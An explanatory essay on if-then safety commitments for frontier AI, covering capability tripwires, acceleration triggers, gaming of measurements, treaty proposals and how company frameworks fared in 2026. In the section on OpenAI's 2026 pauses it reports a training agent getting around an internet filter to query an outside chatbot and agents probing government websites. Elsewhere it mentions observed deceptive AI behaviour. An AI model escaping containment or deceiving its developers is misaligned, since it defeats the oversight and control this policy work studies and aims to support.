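Officials who set a trigger before the data arrive can also decide then what will happen if it is reached. A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise or rule made in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, described the usual form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs research organisation. If an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model until they are.

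### A capability, a test and a protection

Karnofsky's main example is weapons advice. The condition, which he calls a tripwire, is met when an AI model can coach a malicious person with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

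Nobody could safely run the most direct test, which would ask volunteers to build a weapon with the model's help. Testers can give volunteers harmless tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on biology questions probably could not replace an expert adviser, but one that does well might still be far from the tripwire. Models also sometimes do better with different prompts or extra training than they did in testing. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that protections become due when tests show the capability is near, rather than only once it is clearly present.

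*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), recommends large safety margins because tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. It recommends policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. It also calls on the major companies to publish detailed if-then commitments promptly, to cover the time until regulation is ready. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

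The choice of capabilities matters as much as the tests. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six candidates, each an ability to do one of the following:

- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- bring the weapons programmes of several moderately resourced states up to the level of a top team of experts in 2023
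- bring a moderately resourced state's cyber operations up to the level of the leading intelligence services
- dramatically speed up the discovery or use of valuable software vulnerabilities
- dramatically raise the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured for instance in votes changed per dollar
- automate or dramatically accelerate research on AI itself

Holden Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The protections against them also had to be hard to put in place, since companies could adopt easy ones now. He calls the list a sketch and accepts that further analysis may undermine any item on it. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

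A model would meet the condition for AI research if it could either do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost or, by any mechanism, make AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. Anthropic's threshold, described above, has the same two-part structure.

AI that does AI research causes harm less directly than AI that gives weapons advice. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that once AI does the research, a company can't put an upper limit on what its next models will be able to do, so it can't rule out any of the other dangers. The protections are therefore broad. Karnofsky lists security strong enough to resist well-resourced espionage, a plan for detecting AI systems that seek power, and some international framework to keep a race between countries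 from turning violent.

### Why commit before the danger appears?

Karnofsky expects early commitments to appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are imminent expects strong protections soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away expects the commitments to require little more than testing. Companies also have less reason to oppose commitments made in advance, because none yet knows whether its model will be the first to meet the condition. Once a model meets it, the company that built it has a finished product to lose, and its competitors stand to gain if it has to wait.

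An early commitment also means that most of the response lag passes before the warning. In the earlier illustration, a response begun at 2x took effect at about 29x because of the 24-month lag. If the law already exists and officials need only a month to apply it, the response takes effect at about 2.15x. Companies can prepare in the same way. Painter has seen these policies lead companies to hire people for security and safety work that he thinks they would otherwise have neglected, because managers realise that missing protections could delay a new model.

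If the condition never occurs, the commitment restricts nobody and requires only testing and preparation. This makes it easy to promise, and a company that is sure the condition will never occur may sign almost anything and then resist complying if it does. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thinks the approach will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

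Both men also discuss escape clauses, which let a company exceed its own limit if a less careful competitor has, or is close to building, equally dangerous models. Painter thinks companies are quite likely to feel pressure to use these clauses. He wants any company that uses one to admit that it is no longer managing the risk adequately and ask the government to step in.

### Why a capability test can miss the threshold

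Weapons advice is dangerous because of the capability itself, whereas the danger of an intelligence explosion comes from the research loop, and Burtsev argues that the loop does not have to cross its threshold at any particular level of capability. His scenarios illustrate this. The values of R in the table follow from his formula at the point where he places AGI.

| Scenario | R when AGI arrives | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
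|---|---|---|
| Smooth scaling | 0.12 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 0.75 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 1.5 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 3.7 | 0.45 |

A tripwire set at AGI would give the same signal in all four scenarios. By the time AGI arrives, the loop has never compounded in smooth scaling, and in the weak scenario it stopped compounding more than five years earlier. In the other two it has been compounding from the start, for 8.4 and 4.5 years. If the response takes 24 months, officials have decades to spare in smooth scaling, but in the rapid transition their measures arrive a year and a half after superintelligence. The tripwire could still be worth having because AGI would bring dangers of its own, but officials would learn almost nothing about the loop from it.

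A test for automated research would not fully solve this problem. In the weak scenario, the share of each potential gain that survives the development pipeline rises from half at the start to about 99 percent by the time AGI arrives. But frontier hardening doubles over the same period, so R is 0.75 at both points.

Karnofsky's alternative condition, a dramatic acceleration, is closer to the loop, but nobody can observe an acceleration until progress has already sped up. OpenAI's safety framework shows how late such a condition can be met. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to the framework's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold is met if a model does AI research better than the best humans, or if progress is five times as fast as normal for several months. Even if "several" means six and the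 speed stops rising at 5x, OpenAI would already have made roughly three years of normal progress by then. If the speed above normal kept doubling every five months, progress would be about 10x as fast as normal by the end of those six months.

Painter's main worry is that the tests are losing their usefulness. A company usually argues that its model is safe because the model fails tasks easier than the dangerous one, and this argument works only as long as testers can find such tasks. METR built a set of AI research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and by early 2025 AI systems did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Painter suggests basing some conditions on how much companies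 use AI internally, or on reported incidents.

### An illustrative trigger

R would be the natural condition for a commitment about the loop, but nobody can measure it yet. Acceleration attributable to AI, which METR has estimated once, is a possible substitute. The rule below is only an example.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Variable | AI-attributable acceleration over the past year, across all of a company's models, including unreleased ones, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
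| Measurer | An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal data), who reports to a regulator every three months |
| Level and persistence | 1.5x or more in two consecutive readings |
| First response | Within 30 days, the company stops increasing the computing power that its AI agents use for AI research, and the regulator receives the data behind the readings |
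| Exit condition | The regulator lifts the cap when the company shows that agreed protections work; the cap also lapses after six months unless the regulator renews it |
| Revision rule | An independent panel reviews the rule every six months, and any change applies only to later readings |

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the comparison were always with the previous two years, a company that doubled its speed and stayed there would eventually have a reading of 1x.

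The rule also has to state whether it applies to a model or a company. Anthropic's two statements in November 2026 seemed to conflict partly because one was about Mythos 5.2 and the other was about the company. According to thezvi, Cotra had concluded from METR's report before either statement that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. A rule that covers the whole company and its unreleased models would have avoided some of this confusion.

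The 1.5x level is deliberately set to trigger early. If the loop is in the steady state described earlier, with R constant and below one, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.5x corresponds to an R of about 0.33, which leaves a buffer before R reaches one. Because the level is low, the trigger will probably apply to some companies whose loops never compound, so the first response should be modest and easy to undo. On METR's central estimate of 1.7x, Anthropic would already have met the condition in October 2026.

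A company must also be able to carry out the response within 30 days. Painter mentions a developer with about 30 employees that might have to stop all its research to put strong security in place. Work on security against foreign intelligence services therefore has to begin long before the trigger, and a cap on computing power can give a company that is behind on security more time.

The exit condition depends on protections because a cap that worked would itself lower the reading, by reducing AI's contribution to research. If a rule lifted the cap whenever the reading dropped below 1.5x, the cap's own effect would trigger its removal, and the acceleration could then resume.

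METR's *AI action plan comment* supports some of the groundwork for advance commitments. It recommends that the US government measure how far the leading developers have automated their research, and prepare safeguards such as outside oversight of the largest projects and stronger security above some level of capability.

### If the measure is noisy, gamed or withheld

METR's confidence interval for the overall speed-up, 1.5x to 2.8x, implies a standard error of about 0.3. Suppose the evaluator's quarterly readings are that noisy, their errors are independent, and the true AI-attributable acceleration is 1.2x. A rule that acted on a single reading of 1.5x would then give a false alarm in about half of all years. Requiring two such readings in a row would cut this to about 7 percent. But consecutive readings would share most of their data, so the second would prevent fewer false alarms than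 this estimate suggests.

Requiring a second reading also delays detection of some real accelerations. At a true value of 1.7x, any two consecutive readings both reach 1.5x only 56 percent of the time, though the chance of this happening at some point in a year is about 84 percent. The second reading always adds three months. If the speedup above 1x doubles every five months, a company at 1.5x at the first reading will be at about 1.76x by the second. These delays seem acceptable in exchange for far fewer false alarms, unless the first response quickly loses its value.

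Gaming is harder to fix, because companies could change the result without falsifying anything. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic's reading is 1.7x and the trigger applies. The reading drops to 1.4x if the assessor counts extra research chips separately, as Tadepalli does, or to about 1.36x if the assessor instead treats 20 points a year as Anthropic's normal rate. A company could honestly defend any of these choices, but would have a strong reason to prefer the last two.

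The rule should settle such questions before the first measurement. Officials could also require the evaluator to report the result under each of the three definitions, and act if at least two reach the level. That would make it harder to change the outcome by disputing one assumption, but all three estimates would still rely on the same index. If Anthropic's models stopped improving on the tests in that index but got better at everything else, none of the estimates would show the improvement.

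Some behaviour that looks like gaming the rule is harmless or even welcome. A company that slowed its use of AI agents to stay at 1.4x would be doing what the rule was meant to achieve. The problem is a company that keeps the faster pace and hides it, for example by moving its best internal models into a subsidiary that the evaluator can't see.

A company can also withhold the data. If a missing reading has no consequences, the companies with the highest readings have the most to gain from leaving them out, so the data would be missing where the regulator most needs it. The regulator could solve this by counting a missing reading as 1.5x or more, after a short grace period for honest delays. A company with a low reading would then have a reason to report it.

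Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and reveal whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. For a trigger, the regulator could see all the evidence while the public learned only whether the company had met the condition. This would largely answer Anthropic's worry that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors. But even with full access, the regulator would still need to use judgement, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

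*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that outside organisations, not the developer, should decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Outside organisations can also be pressured, but they have no product to release.

### Agreements between states

A rule that binds companies in one country does little about an acceleration in another. Two proposals for conditional commitments between states differ mainly in how much they would require of those states when the condition is met.

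The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024, building on the recommendation in *Science*. The signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Forethought proposed a smaller commitment in a research note. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion appeared to be starting, and would use the month to host a convention on governing it.

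| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Pause and convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI gets too close to a loss of human control | AI benchmarks, investment and economic data suggest that an intelligence explosion is starting |
| Who decides | National AI safety institutes | A panel of leading experts |
| Response | Signatories halt potentially unsafe training within their borders | The US pauses for a month; other countries that verifiably pause can send delegates |
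| End | No fixed date; developers can train models they show to be safe enough | One month, which the convention could extend |

The treaty's supporters argue that it sacrifices little, because current systems are far below the danger level and AI for a single task, such as finding medicines, would be exempt. Once the most powerful countries had signed, each would also have reason to check that the others complied.

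The main objection is that the proposal leaves the central question, how close is too close, to the safety institutes, which had no agreed method for answering it. The Observatory acknowledges that others would have to answer it. It does suggest that developers could continue training general models if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent (1 in 50,000) a year, which it describes as the standard for nuclear reactors. To show this from experience alone, with the usual 95 percent confidence, developers would need about 150,000 years of operation, added up across all models, without a loss of control. They would therefore have to rely on theoretical arguments, which the institutes would have to judge with very little data.

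Threshold models reveal two more problems. The exemption for single-task AI could cover a system that does only AI research, which is what drives the loop. And each country would halt unsafe training only within its own borders, although gains can compound between countries as they can between companies. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, rival blocs are each below the threshold, but they learn enough from one another to reach a joint reproduction number of about 1.15. The first bloc reaches AGI in nine years and superintelligence about four and a half years later.

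Forethought's trigger avoids some of the measurement problems because an expert panel makes the final decision and uses the benchmarks only as guidance. The panel would look for a point before any country dominated or AI could take over, but late enough that politicians could see what was coming. Declaring that point would also give a gradual process a clear starting date, which makes it easier to act on. But the panel could still be wrong, and it would need the companies' private data.

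One objection in the note is that the United States may not want to pause if it is winning, but pausing would lower the risk that others steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. Other countries might use the month to steal model weights, though they could lose their place at the convention if they did. The pause also works only if the leading country is more than a month ahead and the explosion takes months or years, because a convention could not meet in time for one that took days. For very fast explosions, the note suggests agreeing in advance that the pause will start automatically.

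One month is very little time to negotiate rules for AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. The EU's AI Act alone took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The note proposes that diplomats do much of the drafting in advance, as lawyers often do before a constitutional convention. A later pause also loses more progress. If progress is twice as fast as before, a one-month pause loses two months of progress at the old speed, and if it is ten times as fast, the pause loses ten.

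The pause would last only about a month, so officials could accept a loose trigger for it despite the risk of a false alarm. The treaty's halt has no end date, so governments would probably insist on much stronger evidence before starting it, and in a fast transition that evidence could come too late. A combined version would begin with the month's pause and move to the halt only if the convention agreed. Neither proposal includes this sequence, although Forethought's convention could produce restrictions on further AI development.

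A reader of Forethought's note raised two further problems. The panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though overall progress was not exploding. Or everyone might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that were building gradually. The reader also pointed out that most leaders do not expect an intelligence explosion, so some countries might make larger concessions, thinking they will never have to deliver them. That would make a treaty easier to sign, but those countries would have done the least to prepare for keeping it.

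## Have conditional commitments held when their conditions came close?

Anthropic has the longest record of conditional commitments. It kept most of the parts that required testing, reporting and better safeguards. But in February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop if those safeguards weren't ready, less than nine months before it announced that it had met its threshold for AI research. OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026, but after accidents rather than because it had reached a threshold for AI research.

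### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out a series of capability levels and the protections each one required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The original wording was a little softer. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is plainer and publicly commits the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

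Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. By early 2026 its models were close to the lower one, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole system with Version 3.0 of the policy.

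| Version | Condition for AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development | Stronger protections before training or deployment continues |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically speed up the gains from computing power and better algorithms | Stronger protections; at the lower level, also a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the main misalignment risks |
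| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could make two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Security research, logging, alignment tests and outside review, with no unconditional pause |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of overall speed | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity, have AI search the records for threats from staff or AI systems, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test Claude's alignment. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. For example, it says developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious chief executive could not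 use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet do so.

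In a close race with uneven standards, neither promise applies. A single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second. If Anthropic had four competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41 percent chance of getting strong evidence about all four.

Anthropic also changed the wording of the threshold, though this mattered less. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. By 8 July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, it was using the longer definition that it later applied in its August risk report. Some changes made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic would expect to gain 15 points a year on its capability index without AI's help, but had once sustained 18. The new speed must be at least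 double both figures, so the threshold rises from 30 points a year to 36. Another change made the threshold easier to meet by counting expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted in August that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither in November, when it announced that it had met the threshold. So the evidence that it reworded the condition to escape it is weak. The larger change was to the consequence, and Anthropic had made that one in February.

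Under Version 2.2, a model that crossed the higher research threshold would have needed stronger protections before Anthropic could continue. Nobody outside the company can say whether those protections would have been ready, and the old threshold was worded differently, so it isn't certain that the February change prevented a pause. Under the changed policy, no pause was required in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

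### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in Version 3.0 that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

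Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, defended the change. He now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious public goals work better. He also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that political support for slowing AI down fell well short of what he and others had hoped for. His position has changed less than this suggests, since he wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from racing.

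*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes an escape clause from the old policy. If another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its requirements, but it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Under that clause, Anthropic could go ahead once another developer had done so or was about to. It is now willing to go first unless it has evidence that others will hold back, so it is hard to describe the new policy as a natural development of the old one.

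thezvi says people relied on the promise when they made important decisions, and that breaking it makes future coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. Still, he thinks it was better to announce the change openly than to break the policy quietly later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, goes further in a comment that thezvi quotes. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", says Anthropic should never have published it and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold it accountable for breaking its promises.

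Both criticisms can be right. A promise that a company could never have kept was misleading from the start, even if the company had good reasons for dropping it.

### Why the promise became harder to keep

A company can gain by making a promise and gain again by breaking it years later, even if it made the promise honestly. Economists call this time inconsistency. Suppose a company would lose 50 units by stopping, but would gain 5 units of trust from regulators, customers and staff by promising to stop if a certain condition occurs. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the condition will ever occur, the expected loss from the promise is 2.5 units, so the promise is worth making. Once the condition has occurred, the company would lose 50 units by stopping but only, say, 15 units of trust by breaking its word.

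With these invented numbers, the company would keep any promise that loses it less than 15 units. Anthropic did roughly this. A company with larger sales loses more by stopping, so growth makes the problem worse unless the company also loses more by breaking the promise.

Competition adds to this, even for a company that cares mostly about safety. Suppose two equally advanced companies face a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both continue, 8 percent if one stops and 2 percent if both stop. Each company values a one-point reduction at 1 unit. Stopping alone costs a company 5 units because its customers leave for the other, while stopping together costs each of them 3. A company therefore loses 3 units overall if it stops alone and gains 5 if both stop, so neither will stop first, although both would prefer a joint stop.

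Anthropic makes the stronger claim that stopping while its competitors continue could leave the world less safe. Whether that is true depends on how much its presence at the frontier reduces risk and how much its progress speeds up those competitors, and nobody has measured either.

Burtsev's model gives a reason to think that one laboratory could make a difference by stopping alone. In the earlier example, two laboratories have a joint reproduction number of 1.1, but each would be at only 0.6 without the other's advances, so the compounding would end if either stopped. This holds only if the remaining laboratory is below the threshold by itself. If its own reproduction number were 1.2, its gains would continue to compound.

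### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind's are in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's are in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its framework.

| Company | Threshold | Response | Who decides |
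|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
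| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the safety case | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stricter security and a review of the safety case | The same |
| Anthropic | Replacement of research staff, or a doubling of speed | The plans described above | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |

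OpenAI's framework has the strongest response, but its trigger comes much later than Anthropic's. If the speedup above the normal rate doubles every five months, as in the earlier illustration, progress takes ten months to go from 2x to 5x, and the threshold then requires several months at that speed. OpenAI would not have to halt until more than a year after Anthropic had announced a doubling. A superhuman AI researcher could trigger the halt sooner, but by then the AI would be better at research than the people trying to control it.

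OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. All three companies judge for themselves whether they have met the condition, and at least two have made their commitments depend partly on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. These measures followed the July attack on Hugging Face.

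OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The company said an agent in a training run had got around an internet filter on 20 September and sent a query to an outside chatbot. It stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

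OpenAI also acted on one threshold it had set in advance for cyberattacks. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model would reach the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet tighter controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September and restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, but began releasing a version with safeguards two days later. Capability thresholds can therefore change what a company does, although this one delayed and limited a product without stopping it.

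The pauses are evidence against the claim that no company will ever stop while its competitors continue. But stopping is easier after an agent escapes than during an acceleration. An escape threatens the company's own systems, brings investigators, and points to a repair after which training can resume. An acceleration harms nobody at first, and it is what the company has been trying to achieve. OpenAI also decided how long to stop and what would allow it to restart only after the event, so nobody could have known either beforehand.

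### What the law requires

None of the main rules in force or due to take effect soon sets a trigger tied to AI research automation.

| Rule | Legal force | How it treats AI research automation | Who sets and judges thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Covers catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, with no research trigger | The company; the state attorney general can enforce the law |
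| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Largely follows California | The company, under state oversight |
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | Lists the ability to automate AI research as something to consider in assessing risk | The company; the EU's AI Office can challenge its assessment |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary and unenforceable | No trigger in the reported terms, which cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company, with its auditor |

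The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve an AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escapes its developer's control. AI research that has started to compound is not in itself such an incident. The company might have to discuss the possibility in its reports, but the law would not make it slow down.

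SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company wrote a research trigger into its framework, the state could fine it for ignoring the trigger. But the company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less in any document that the state can enforce. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate and weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of AI that matters most for the feedback loop. Anthropic says in its main policy that it will deal with legal requirements in separate documents where they differ.

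Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of his own, including the company's support for SB 53, its strict filters on biology requests and its decision to delay Mythos. thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. He also reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law and was not clearly better than passing nothing. If Congress adopted such a bill, even the limited duties in California and New York could disappear.

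A law with its own trigger would avoid the problem of companies weakening their promises. No legislature has passed such a law, so its effect on AI companies is untested.

### Other ways to make a promise hold

Companies can also make promises that depend on each other. In September 2026 Amodei called for the leading developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. The president's opposition matters because governments are best placed to punish a company that cheats. Anthropic promised on its own to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match it. The companies thus agreed quickly on inspection, which is a small burden, but by early November they had announced no joint limit on pace. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that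 it had met its threshold partly because of what it expected from future models, which suggests it was not about to slow down.

Anthropic thinks outside parties should eventually decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. Under its current policy, its own executives make the decision, and outside reviewers publish comments, usually within 30 days of receiving a risk report. METR published its criticism of the February risk report about three months after Anthropic released the model in question. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews since April, but thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

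Even so, an outside judge might not have changed much in 2026. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November METR and Anthropic reached similar conclusions within days of each other. An outside judge would matter more at a company that had not invited METR in, or under a rule with heavier consequences, because the company would then have more reason to deny meeting the condition.

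Commitments to small steps have the best record. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every later model that was clearly more capable. It kept that promise for Opus 4.6 without first having to settle whether the model had crossed a research threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company completed one of the measures it had planned for the threshold, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared the results with those of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws.

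Companies can also fail to keep minor rules. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It reasonably said that the longer interval would prevent rushed and lower-quality testing, but it had also loosened its own rule while under pressure.

Nobody has yet tried an automatic step of moderate cost, such as the temporary cap on computing power for AI agents described earlier, which would cost a company much more than a report and much less than a halt. By the reasoning above, whether the company complied voluntarily would depend on how much trust it would lose by not complying, so a legal penalty would be most useful for measures of this size.

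### Retroactive commitments

Some people argue that companies should honour the commitments they would have made years ago. In 2020, many people concerned about AI would probably have named deceptive behaviour, or an AI that pretended to share its developers' goals, as a reason to stop. Researchers have since observed behaviour that looks like both. On this view, companies should pause until safety researchers agree on suitable protections and the companies have put them in place. Supporters say this holds even if some of the cases are ambiguous, because companies should stop when a system might be dangerous.

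The argument is appealing because it exposes a habit of explaining away each warning once it arrives. Yudkowsky described the same habit in people's reactions when computers learned to play chess. The argument's weakness is that nobody signed the 2020 commitments, so whoever writes them today already knows which conditions have come true and could just as easily list conditions that have not.

Some early conditions were also set in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as grounds for stricter protections. In October 2024 the company concluded that the level it had chosen did not require them, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. That may have been an honest correction or a convenient one, and outsiders have little way to tell because Anthropic made the judgement itself. There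 would be much less room for doubt if a company had to get an independent panel to agree to any loosening of a condition before it tested its next model.

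## Does the case for early action rest on untestable premises?

A panel can judge whether a company has met a condition, but not whether the theory behind the condition is right. Some critics of early action object that nobody can judge the theory, because no observation would count against it. Threshold models predict that progress can look normal shortly before it explodes. If progress looks normal, supporters can say they expected this, and if it speeds up, they can say the explosion has begun.

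The same reasoning would justify any restriction at any time, because its conclusion does not depend on what AI systems can do. In 1990 or 2010, someone could have argued that AI might be just below a threshold, that nobody would notice before it crossed, and that waiting for proof would therefore be fatal.

The untestability objection is partly about probability. Evidence changes a belief only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. If calm is certain whether or not a threshold lies ahead, a year of calm does not change the probability that one does. But calm does count against a threshold theory that includes a date. If officials see a 50 percent chance that the loop will cross its threshold in the next ten years, with every moment equally likely, and expect the effect to be plain three years after the crossing, then three years of calm would not change their estimate.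 Eight years would reduce it to 33 percent, and thirteen would reduce it to zero. The objection therefore applies fully only to people who won't say when, or at what level of automation, they expect the crossing.

### What the critics argue

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, they say, but human extinction has no similar past cases. Physicists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, but nobody has a theory that would allow a similar estimate for AI.

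That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. Track records can't show who is right. If one forecaster always gave the true probabilities, and another did the same but never went below 1 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule to show reliably which was better.

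Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what officials do with such numbers. When the possible loss is enormous, even a made-up probability can justify almost any action. In the earlier example, an action that cost 10 units was worth taking above a probability of 10 percent, because the loss was 100 units. If the claimed loss is a thousand times larger, the action is worth taking above 0.01 percent, a probability nobody can tell from zero.

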